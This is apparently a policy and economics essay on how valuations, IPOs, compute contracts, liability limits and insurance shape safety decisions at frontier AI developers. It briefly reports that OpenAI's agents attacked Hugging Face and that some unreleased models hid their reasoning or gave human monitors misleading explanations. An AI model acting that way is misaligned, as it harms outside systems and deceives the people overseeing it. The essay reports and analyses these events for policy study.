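Some of the suppliers also sell Claude to their own customers. Sales through large technology partners made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Anthropic warned that these partners could restrict its business or compete with it. Google and Amazon therefore have influence over Anthropic even though their Class N shares carry no general vote.

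These commitments probably give Anthropic little reason to avoid a delay of a few weeks. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the IPO, enough to cover two to three years of the cloud payments. It could also use the chips to serve customers while it waited. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford if customers left for newer models, and Anthropic would still have to pay its bills even though the founders hold 50.1% of the votes.

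## Whether market signals change what developers do

When frontier developers explain why they loosened a safety commitment, they cite rivals rather than investors. The developers' policies and their employees' accounts are good evidence that competition and deadlines affect decisions about safety. It is much harder to tell whether valuations have a separate effect, because a developer that wants a higher valuation does mostly the same things as one that only wants to beat its rivals.

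### Four possible causes of haste

A developer may hurry to support its share price or raise money, to win customers, to attract staff, or to keep its country ahead of another. Each motive would produce a different pattern of behavior.

| Reason to hurry | When the developer should speed up | When it should slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Share price and funding | Before a funding round or share sale | Once it has the money |
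| Customers | When a rival releases a better model | When it has a clear lead, or more demand than it can serve |
| Staff | When researchers leave for rivals with stronger models | When researchers threaten to leave over safety |
| Rivalry between states | When foreign developers catch up | When governments agree on limits |

These causes reinforce each other. A better model wins customers, their spending raises the valuation, and a higher valuation makes the shares employees receive as pay worth more. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, which relays a Reuters analysis from September 2026, describes developers racing simultaneously for the best model, the computing power to train the next one, and a stock market listing. Each new capability helps justify the next funding round. If a developer speeds up after a rival's release, it could be defending its customers, its valuation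 or both.

The most useful evidence would come from events that change one possible cause of developers' haste and leave the others alone. Purchases by index funds, for example, can raise a company's share price without bringing it new customers. If a developer tested its models for longer after such a rise, when it could raise money more cheaply, its earlier haste was probably due in part to funding pressure. An agreement between the United States and China to limit training would remove much of the rivalry between the two countries, but American developers would still compete with each other for customers. If they kept rushing to reach the limit, commercial pressure would be the likelier reason.

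Funding needs do not always outweigh caution, at least by the cruder test of whether developers ever slow down when they need money. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned a postponement in late October 2026, before its IPO raised $81 billion, although the company announced its six-week training delay only on 30 November, after the sale. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, shortly before the press reported that it was seeking $30 billion. But these pauses followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and the company may have thought that another attack would worry investors more than a delay.

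### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The clearest documents are developers' voluntary policies for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic has had one since September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

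Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason, which also appears in the racing models, was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

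The new policy commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations:

- Anthropic clearly leads. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

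Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to hurry is strongest. Both apply only to "highly capable" models. Under the July 2026 version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it added that it may pause in other situations too, a change it called mostly a clarification. The resulting wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, is that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which allows a pause without requiring one. Anthropic used that freedom in November to delay its next training run without waiting for its rivals.

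Anthropic also pointed to competitors in its public explanations. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

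People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite argues that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That person also accepts that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong comments on the same post, a critic calls the change "massive" and recalls that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies.

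The critic has the better argument about what the old policy meant, because being free to rewrite a promise later is different from making a promise that applies only if others do the same. So far, the practical effect has been smaller than the change in wording. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that the company dropped its pause commitment without lowering any of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own and costs about the same to adopt. Competition could raise standards that way, although Anthropic did not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

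The new policy dates from February, the same month Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. The funding round may have affected when the company acted, but it can hardly have been the origin of the idea, because the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for the change for about a year. When that push began, Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion and its IPO was more than a year and a half away.

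OpenAI had adopted a clause about competitors ten months earlier, in April 2025. It announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that the clause attracted criticism. The full *Preparedness Framework* allows an adjustment only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a system, judges that its own change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

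These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards in one step, but they do not prevent a gradual decline. Suppose a rival's safeguards score 40 out of 100 and OpenAI lowers its own from 80 to 60. If the rival then drops to 20, OpenAI could drop to 40 and still be more careful than the rival. The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is supposed to stop this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met.

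OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and applying tougher safeguards during development, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. That is a lot of computing power to give up for a company short of chips, and OpenAI accepted it while it still needed to raise money.

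Neither company cites its valuation as a reason for these clauses, but this is only weak evidence that valuations played no part, because few companies would admit to weakening a safety policy to please investors. Anthropic comes closest to admitting this when it says its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The clauses are strong evidence that rivals affect what developers promise, but only moderate evidence that rivals affect what developers do.

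### Shortened testing

Reports of shorter safety tests describe what developers did rather than what they promised, but most of the sources are anonymous. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the approach "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). All three articles repeat the Financial Times investigation, so they do not confirm one another.

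OpenAI probably reduced its testing by less than the drop from months to days suggests. Automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks, and the framework OpenAI published the same month relied on them, with deeper reviews where necessary. But the Financial Times' sources also described less thorough work and fewer resources, which automation does not explain.

A New York Times investigation from September 2026, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, provides better evidence because its reporters saw internal messages. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added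 no further security measures.

An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and had slowed some of its AI development. Nobody has shown that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack. The exchange shows that OpenAI put a release date ahead of a specific safety warning, which is what critics of market pressure worry about. It leaves unclear whether OpenAI set that date to please investors, keep customers or match a rival.

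Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told the newspaper that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, which he accused of bad security and sloppy training, though he said other developers were not much better. If he is right, market pressure cannot fully explain the problem, because OpenAI's competitors face much of the same pressure and handled it somewhat better.

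Outside testers feel the time pressure too. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, citing the Financial Times, reports that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, had taken sick leave because of stress. People there blamed tight schedules and fears about what the models could do. Exhausted testers may miss faults even when a developer gives them access to a model.

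Both OpenAI cases happened at a private company, so developers can rush even without a stock market listing. Private developers also depend on investors, though.

### What employees say

Employees know more about a developer's decisions than outsiders do, and many have spoken about the pace of work. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that some safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026. In July, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself.

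Senior people who stayed have also expressed concern. Reporter.gr reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading developers be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they need one to build confidence in their safety measures. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Some employees at both companies want their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down, but deep distrust between Altman and Amodei is an obstacle.

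The broadest account is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), for which Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given human monitors misleading explanations. Employees feared that their leaders would put profits before safety, and some wanted all new training to stop. They also saw their leaders as focused on growth, investment and the race with China, according to the New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

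The employees therefore blame both money and rivalry between states, without saying how much each contributes. They describe what they fear their leaders will do, rather than a particular decision that investors caused. In response, OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

Even if all two dozen sources worked at Anthropic, they would make up only about 0.5% of its 5,300 employees, and satisfied employees have less reason to call a reporter. But many employees own shares in the company they criticise. Those who risk both their jobs and the value of their shares have little financial reason to exaggerate the danger.

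Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, the first day of trading, and that Coxon spoke to them. The protesters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Their protest concerned Anthropic's research plans and is not evidence that the listing had changed them.

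Competition for staff usually favours speed, since many researchers want to work on the strongest models, but resignations and protests show that it can also favour caution. A developer cannot easily replace safety researchers who leave, and it may slow down to keep the rest.

### Bills that assume growth

Anthropic's contracts for computing power are a more concrete source of pressure. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal breakdown of roughly $450 billion in cloud agreements. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It will pay up to $86 billion more to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda.

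These payments of $45 billion to $64 billion a year would take 67% to 95% of Anthropic's revenue, which was at an annual rate of $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To spend no more than half of its revenue on these agreements, the company would need $90 billion to $129 billion a year, or 1.3 to 1.9 times that rate.

Anthropic could reach that level within a few quarters if it kept growing at its recent rate. It would be in trouble if customers left during a long pause. Its lenders already see some risk. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below the investment grade that cautious investors require.

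The contracts show that Anthropic needs growth, but not that investors forced it to grow. The company signed them because it expected demand for its models to rise quickly. A developer that ordered as much computing power out of rivalry or conviction would face the same bills. The contracts make it expensive to slow down, whatever the original reason for going fast.

Investors can probably put more pressure on OpenAI than on Anthropic, because OpenAI depends more on new funding. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and it had spent little of the money it had raised. If OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion were all cash, the $20 billion it was trying to raise in December would last about four and a half months.

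The reports of rushed testing are about OpenAI, as this would predict. But the two companies also differ in their leaders, culture and security practices, and a comparison of two companies cannot show which difference is responsible.

### Amodei's promises

Amodei said at Anthropic's listing that the company would not give in to business pressure. The founders' voting control makes this promise more believable, but it does not protect them from pressure by suppliers, lenders or customers.

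Amodei gives a different reason for continuing in his two essays on slowing down, published in September and November 2026. In the second, he rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", KTVU reports. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He wants the government to block developers from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless the models' safety and security have improved to match.

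Rivalry between states would explain why Anthropic refuses to stop, but it is a less convincing reason to move a few weeks faster. According to Amodei, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so each has a close domestic rival whatever happens abroad. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which can use it to justify continued development without mentioning profit. Employees at both companies also spoke of the race with China, which makes it more likely that leaders use the argument internally and not only in public.

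METR, a testing organisation working under contract with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. At that pace, even if Anthropic halted work completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the 2025 pace.

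The essays may still be sincere, since a company that wants everyone to slow down but expects to lose if it slows alone would behave in much the same way. So would a company that wanted a reputation for caution without giving up much. Anthropic must decide in January whether to extend the training delay, and that decision will be better evidence than either essay, particularly if a competitor has released a stronger model by then.

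### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied how financial pressure affects safety in industries with many more companies and better data than frontier AI. Their results make it plausible that such pressure could affect AI developers.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined American companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts. Managers of such companies have often made an extra effort to reach the target, because share prices tend to fall when a company misses it. Caskey and Ozel combined analysts' forecasts with injury records that individual workplaces sent to the federal safety regulator.

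About one in 24 employees suffered a work-related injury or illness at companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. That is about 47 more cases in a workforce of 10,000. General success or failure cannot easily explain the difference, because injuries were more common at the companies in between than at those that did worse or better.

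Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in spending that managers can adjust at short notice. The pattern was stronger where unions were weaker and where insurance premiums depended less on a company's injury claims. Managers seem to have cut safety most when others bore the consequences. The study cannot fully rule out other causes, because no outside event determined which companies came close to their targets.

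*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) compares injury rates at workplaces owned by listed American companies before and after private equity funds bought the companies and took them off the stock market. Injury rates fell by more than 10% and stayed lower, as one would expect if pressure from the stock market had led managers to neglect safety.

The new owners also changed many other things, including managers and equipment, and they did not choose their targets at random. However, buyouts usually add debt, which should make safety worse. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rise when companies have more debt or suddenly lose cash, and fall when they receive unexpected cash. That earlier study may be the most relevant to AI, because it concerns the need for money rather than the share price,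 and applies more naturally to a developer such as OpenAI.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) has the strongest design. Companies that list on a stock exchange differ from those that stay private, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Bernstein instead studied American companies that had applied to go public, some of which then withdrew. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq fell in the two months after they applied. A fall in the whole market has little to do with the quality of one company's research, so it works almost like a lottery for which applicants complete their listing.

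Going public reduced the quality of companies' own inventions by about 40%, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not change. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed produced less valuable work, and the companies bought more inventions from outside. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss.

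### What carries over to AI

The injury studies are most relevant to safety work that a manager can cut without anyone noticing for a while. An AI developer about to miss a forecast could give its safety testers fewer chips for a month, and customers would probably see no difference. Anthropic's first full quarter as a listed company will end in March 2027, so pressure to meet forecasts has barely had time to appear there.

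The percentages do not apply to AI developers. Factory injuries are common enough for managers to learn what cutting safety costs them, and the employer pays part of that cost. A developer that shortens its tests for catastrophic risks may see no harm for years and conclude that the tests were unnecessary, so the temptation to cut safety could be greater in AI. A developer that releases a model early may also win customers for years, while a factory that cuts safety saves some money that quarter.

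Bernstein's results matter for AI if safety research resembles the ambitious, long-term work that declined after companies went public. They are less worrying for Anthropic, whose founders are very hard to dismiss, than for a company that could remove its founders more easily. But inventors also left after companies went public, and voting control does nothing to keep researchers whose shares have made them rich.

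No study seems to have measured whether a change in a frontier developer's valuation changed how it treated safety. Bernstein's method could in principle do this by comparing developers that raised money just before a market fall with developers whose fundraising plans the fall disrupted, to see which group then tested its models for longer. The sell-off of November 2026 came close to allowing such a comparison, since Anthropic completed its IPO that month and OpenAI postponed its own. But that gives a sample of only two companies, while Bernstein had well over a thousand.

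Studying many decisions within each company would help more than waiting for new developers to appear. If developers published how many days and how much computing power they spent testing each model, an analyst could check whether tests became shorter before funding rounds and quarterly results, or only after a rival's release. Reports about testing times now depend mostly on leaks. Unhappy employees are more likely to leak, so these reports probably overrepresent rushed tests.

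## Why share prices leave out most of the cost of a catastrophe

When a company harms outsiders, its shares tend to lose about as much value in total as the company will have to pay. A catastrophe could cost more than the whole company is worth, and nobody can make shareholders pay the difference. The share price would then leave out most of the cost even if investors judged the danger correctly.

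### What the owners can lose

Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the harm it would do and W the value of the company that causes it. If courts make the company pay for everything,

society's expected loss = p × L

owners' expected loss = p × (the smaller of L and W).

Suppose W is $1.3 trillion, roughly the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares after its first day of trading. The company shortens a safety test, which raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society's expected loss rises by $10 billion and the owners' by $1.3 billion. If an earlier release is worth $2 billion to the company, the company's value rises by $0.7 billion, although society as a whole is $8 billion worse off.

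| Harm from the disaster | Society's added expected loss | Owners' added expected loss | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $1.3 trillion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.3 billion | 13% |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1.3 billion | 1.3% |

The limit on owners' losses matters only for enormous disasters, and it matters less as valuations rise. In March 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, its owners would have borne at most 0.6% of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster.

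For smaller disasters, the owners' share of the cost depends on what fraction s of the harm courts charge to the company. The owners' expected loss is p times the smaller of sL and W. This fraction could be low even when the model at fault is known. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. A shop that loses customers in a recession would rarely have a claim against the developer. If the total cost were $3 trillion and courts charged the developer only for the $100 billion of direct damage, its owners would bear about 3% of the cost, even though the company was worth 13 times what it owed.

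### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. In a larger example, an electricity company with $100 million of assets is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant even if it is too dangerous to be worth building, and then spend too little on making it safe.

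The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than proper care. Suppose a company has $30 billion and could cause an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $2.7 billion would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 2%, lowering the expected harm by $8 billion.

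- Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company at most 8% of $30 billion, or $2.4 billion. The company skips it.
- Under negligence, the precaution frees the company from liability altogether, which saves it 10% of $30 billion, or $3 billion. The company takes it.

Negligence works better here only because the court knows what proper care is. For frontier AI, experts disagree about which precautions are enough. A careful company also pays nothing for the remaining 2% risk, so it has no reason to ask whether the activity is worth that risk.

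It is less clear how much this matters for today's developers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concluded that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay for the harm one causes, was not the industry's main problem, though he had expected it to be. He asked whether each developer could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet and Meta clearly could. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might not have, but it now has enough cash to pay such a bill several times over. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, ready for an accident. He thinks the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence distort decisions more.

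That conclusion holds for a $20 billion accident, but no developer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. The victims might not even receive the $1.3 trillion that the owners lost, because most of a developer's market value comes from profits it has yet to earn. A disaster that ended those profits would wipe out that value without producing any money for the victims.

### When nobody survives to collect

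Human extinction is the extreme case, and it affects prices in a different way. No share, bond or house is worth anything to anyone afterwards. If X is what an asset would be worth without this danger, and q is the probability of extinction before the asset pays its owner, then

price = (1 − q) × X.

The factor (1 − q) is the same for every asset that pays at the same time, so it cancels out when an investor compares two such assets.

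Suppose two developers would each be worth $1,000 billion if there were no risk of extinction. The risk is 1%, so each has a market value of $990 billion. One then skips its safety tests, which makes its business 5% more valuable and raises the risk to 2%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless developer | $990 billion | $1,029 billion | +3.9% |
| Careful developer | $990 billion | $980 billion | −1.0% |
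| A chain of bakeries | $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion | −1.0% |

The reckless developer is now worth 5% more than the careful one, and would be at any level of risk. The extra danger does lower its value, which would otherwise have reached $1,039.5 billion. But the danger lowers the value of the careful developer and the bakeries by the same proportion, and their owners get nothing in return. An investor worried about extinction therefore gains no protection by selling the reckless developer's shares and buying the careful one's.

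No one can profit from being right about extinction after it happens. A trader who thinks the market underestimates the risk can gain only if other investors come to agree beforehand. If they did, interest rates should rise, but bond yields fell around the release of new AI models.

Extinction risk reduces the value of later payments more. If the risk is 0.1% every year, a dollar due next year loses 0.1% of its value and a dollar due in ten years loses about 1%. Shares in AI developers, whether careful or reckless, depend on distant profits, so they should fall more than shares in a mature business.

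*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) adds another reason extinction risk might lower the price of AI shares more than others. Extinction is most likely in the futures where AI is extremely powerful, and those are also the futures where AI shares would pay the most. A simplified example has two equally likely futures. In the ordinary one, an AI share pays $50 and a share in another industry pays $100. In the one with powerful AI, the AI share pays $250 and the other share still pays $100. Without any risk of extinction, the shares are worth $150 and $100 on average. If powerful AI brings a 10% chance of extinction, the AI share falls to $137.50, a loss of 8.3%, and the other share falls to $95, a loss of 5%. Investors can therefore penalize AI as a whole for extinction risk, but they still have no reason to single out the developer that causes most of it.

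In the same model, harm to other people can also raise the price of AI shares. Investors who fear that AI will take their income buy these shares as partial insurance, and the greater their fear, the more they will pay.

Smaller disasters are different because investors survive them. If an accident would bankrupt only the reckless developer and send its customers to a rival, an investor can sell the reckless developer's shares, buy the rival's and collect the gain afterwards. Share prices can then reflect how careful each developer is. They are therefore more useful as a warning about accidents that ruin one company than about the disasters that would do the most harm.

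Society would lose far more in an extinction than a company's owners would. In some scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone would give up a substantial share of all consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible. Matheny (2007), quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), calls extinction risks market failures because no individual notices a benefit from paying to reduce them.

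### Investors who own many companies

Many investors own shares in hundreds of companies, including some that a disaster would hurt, so they should care about more than the developer's own losses. Suppose the $10 trillion disaster would wipe out the developer and cost other listed companies $4 trillion, while households and governments would bear the rest. Suppose also that hurrying adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and brings the developer $6.5 billion of business, $4 billion of it taken from listed rivals.

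| Effect of hurrying | Owner of the developer alone | Owner of all listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra business | +$6.5 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Added expected loss from disaster | −$1.3 billion | −$5.3 billion |
| Total | +$5.2 billion | −$2.8 billion |

An investor who owns shares in every company would want the developer to slow down. But the developer's share price would still rise, because a share is a claim on one company's profits. The expected damage to airlines and banks lowers their share prices, not the developer's. If the investor sells the developer's shares in protest, the airlines and banks in the portfolio are just as exposed as before.

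Diversified owners can therefore press for caution by voting their shares, but not through the share price. Founders or a foundation can outvote them at most frontier developers. Diversified owners also have a financial interest only in losses that affect their portfolios, so in this example they would ignore the $4.7 trillion that falls on households and governments, and any deaths that cost companies nothing.

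Diversified investors still pay less for shares that would collapse when everything else does, because people value money more when they are poor. If investors count a dollar lost in a general disaster as three ordinary dollars, the $1.3 billion loss lowers the developer's value by $3.9 billion. This penalizes the developer for the danger, but if the disaster would also ruin its rivals, their shares lose value for the same reason, whether or not they are careful.

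### Lenders and the fear of a crackdown

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about disasters, and they can charge a higher interest rate or demand safeguards before they lend. This works well for accidents that could bankrupt the borrower, but a lender can lose no more than its loan. On a $50 billion loan, an extra 0.1% yearly chance of losing it all justifies about $50 million more in interest a year. That is 0.5% of the $10 billion that the same increase in risk costs society in the earlier example. A lender with collateral may also collect before the victims do, which gives it even less reason to consider how many victims there could be.

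Fear of regulation can affect prices much more. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a public and regulatory backlash hurt the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout argues that an AI accident could do the same to frontier developers. If an accident did $2 billion of damage and the government's response halved the value of a $1.3 trillion company, the owners would lose $650 billion, or 325 times the damage. Investors could then have more reason to demand caution about such accidents than the harm alone would justify.

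A crackdown would hit careful developers too, which weakens this pressure. Suppose three developers are each worth $1.3 trillion, and one of them raises the chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points. Each loses $0.65 billion of value, so the reckless company's share price falls no further than its rivals' and it bears only a third of the loss it causes. This is the hazard externality described in the racing models.

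A shared reputation can also make companies hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, the case began to reveal damaging facts about both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. The American nuclear industry built an effective system for inspecting its own plants, but only after the accident and under the threat of more regulation.

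Investors might also expect a rescue rather than a crackdown. If a government thinks its economy or defence depends on a developer, it may rescue the company after a disaster or pay for the emergency response. This expectation would raise the share price and weaken the incentive to be careful. Either way, a crackdown cannot cost the owners more than W, and after human extinction there would be no government to impose one.

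### What insurers cover in 2026

An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a direct reason to check how careful its customer is, but insurers have so far accepted very little of the risk from frontier AI. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from before Anthropic's listing, reprinted by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

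The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies written for something else, which neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Insurers charge nothing for a risk they haven't noticed, so silent cover gives nobody a reason to be careful.

Insurers have begun to remove cover for AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. One of them removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer WR Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to do so yet. Marsh, the largest insurance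 broker, objected that exclusions would create more disputes and said it would advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

Other insurers are selling cover specifically for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a customer's models before insuring them and refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Deloitte forecasts that the global market for AI cover could reach $4.8 billion in annual premiums by 2032. At that rate, a $10 trillion loss would use up about 2,000 years of premiums, even if insurers saved all of them for a single disaster.

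Insurers mainly fear that many customers will make claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a widely used model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments.

A hypothetical insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $1 billion a year and almost never more than $1.3 billion. If all the businesses use the same model, and a single fault with a 1% chance a year would hit all of them, the average cost is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion in a bad one. That could bankrupt the insurer, making it judgment-proof too.

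Existing insurance policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are some of the main ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think disasters that cost more than about $50 billion are almost impossible to insure in ordinary private markets.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Whether insurance reduces harm overall depends first on whether the insurer can observe a customer's precautions. Shavell (2005) models this in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. If the insurer can observe precautions, it charges careful customers less, so customers take the right amount of care, and compulsory insurance improves care. If it cannot, it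 has to charge everyone the same, and compulsory insurance weakens care.

Companies that could not pay for a disaster will seldom choose to buy full insurance. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. This is the economic case for making insurance compulsory. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents that give it some support. They found that companies unable to pay took less care and that compulsory insurance improved results.

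Trout's 2025 article gives two conditions for insurers to reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. First, something must already be making companies less careful than they should be. Second, the insurer must be willing and able to correct this, which depends on the customer, the risk, the kind of insurer and how much insurers compete.

He expects little benefit for everyday errors that hurt customers, because customers already punish those. He expects much more for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Insurers have some advantages there:

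- Regulators make them plan for disasters. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.
- An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them wins the race, so it can demand the same tests from all of them.
- Safety research by one developer also helps its rivals, which discourages each from paying for it. A shared insurer would benefit from the research through fewer claims at all its customers.

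Insurers have also failed at this job. Some charged too little to win customers, and some helped companies avoid liability by hiding information. American nuclear operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout thinks a later arrangement worked better, in which the operators set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. To buy a policy, an operator has to join an industry institute that inspects its plants, and the results affect its premium.

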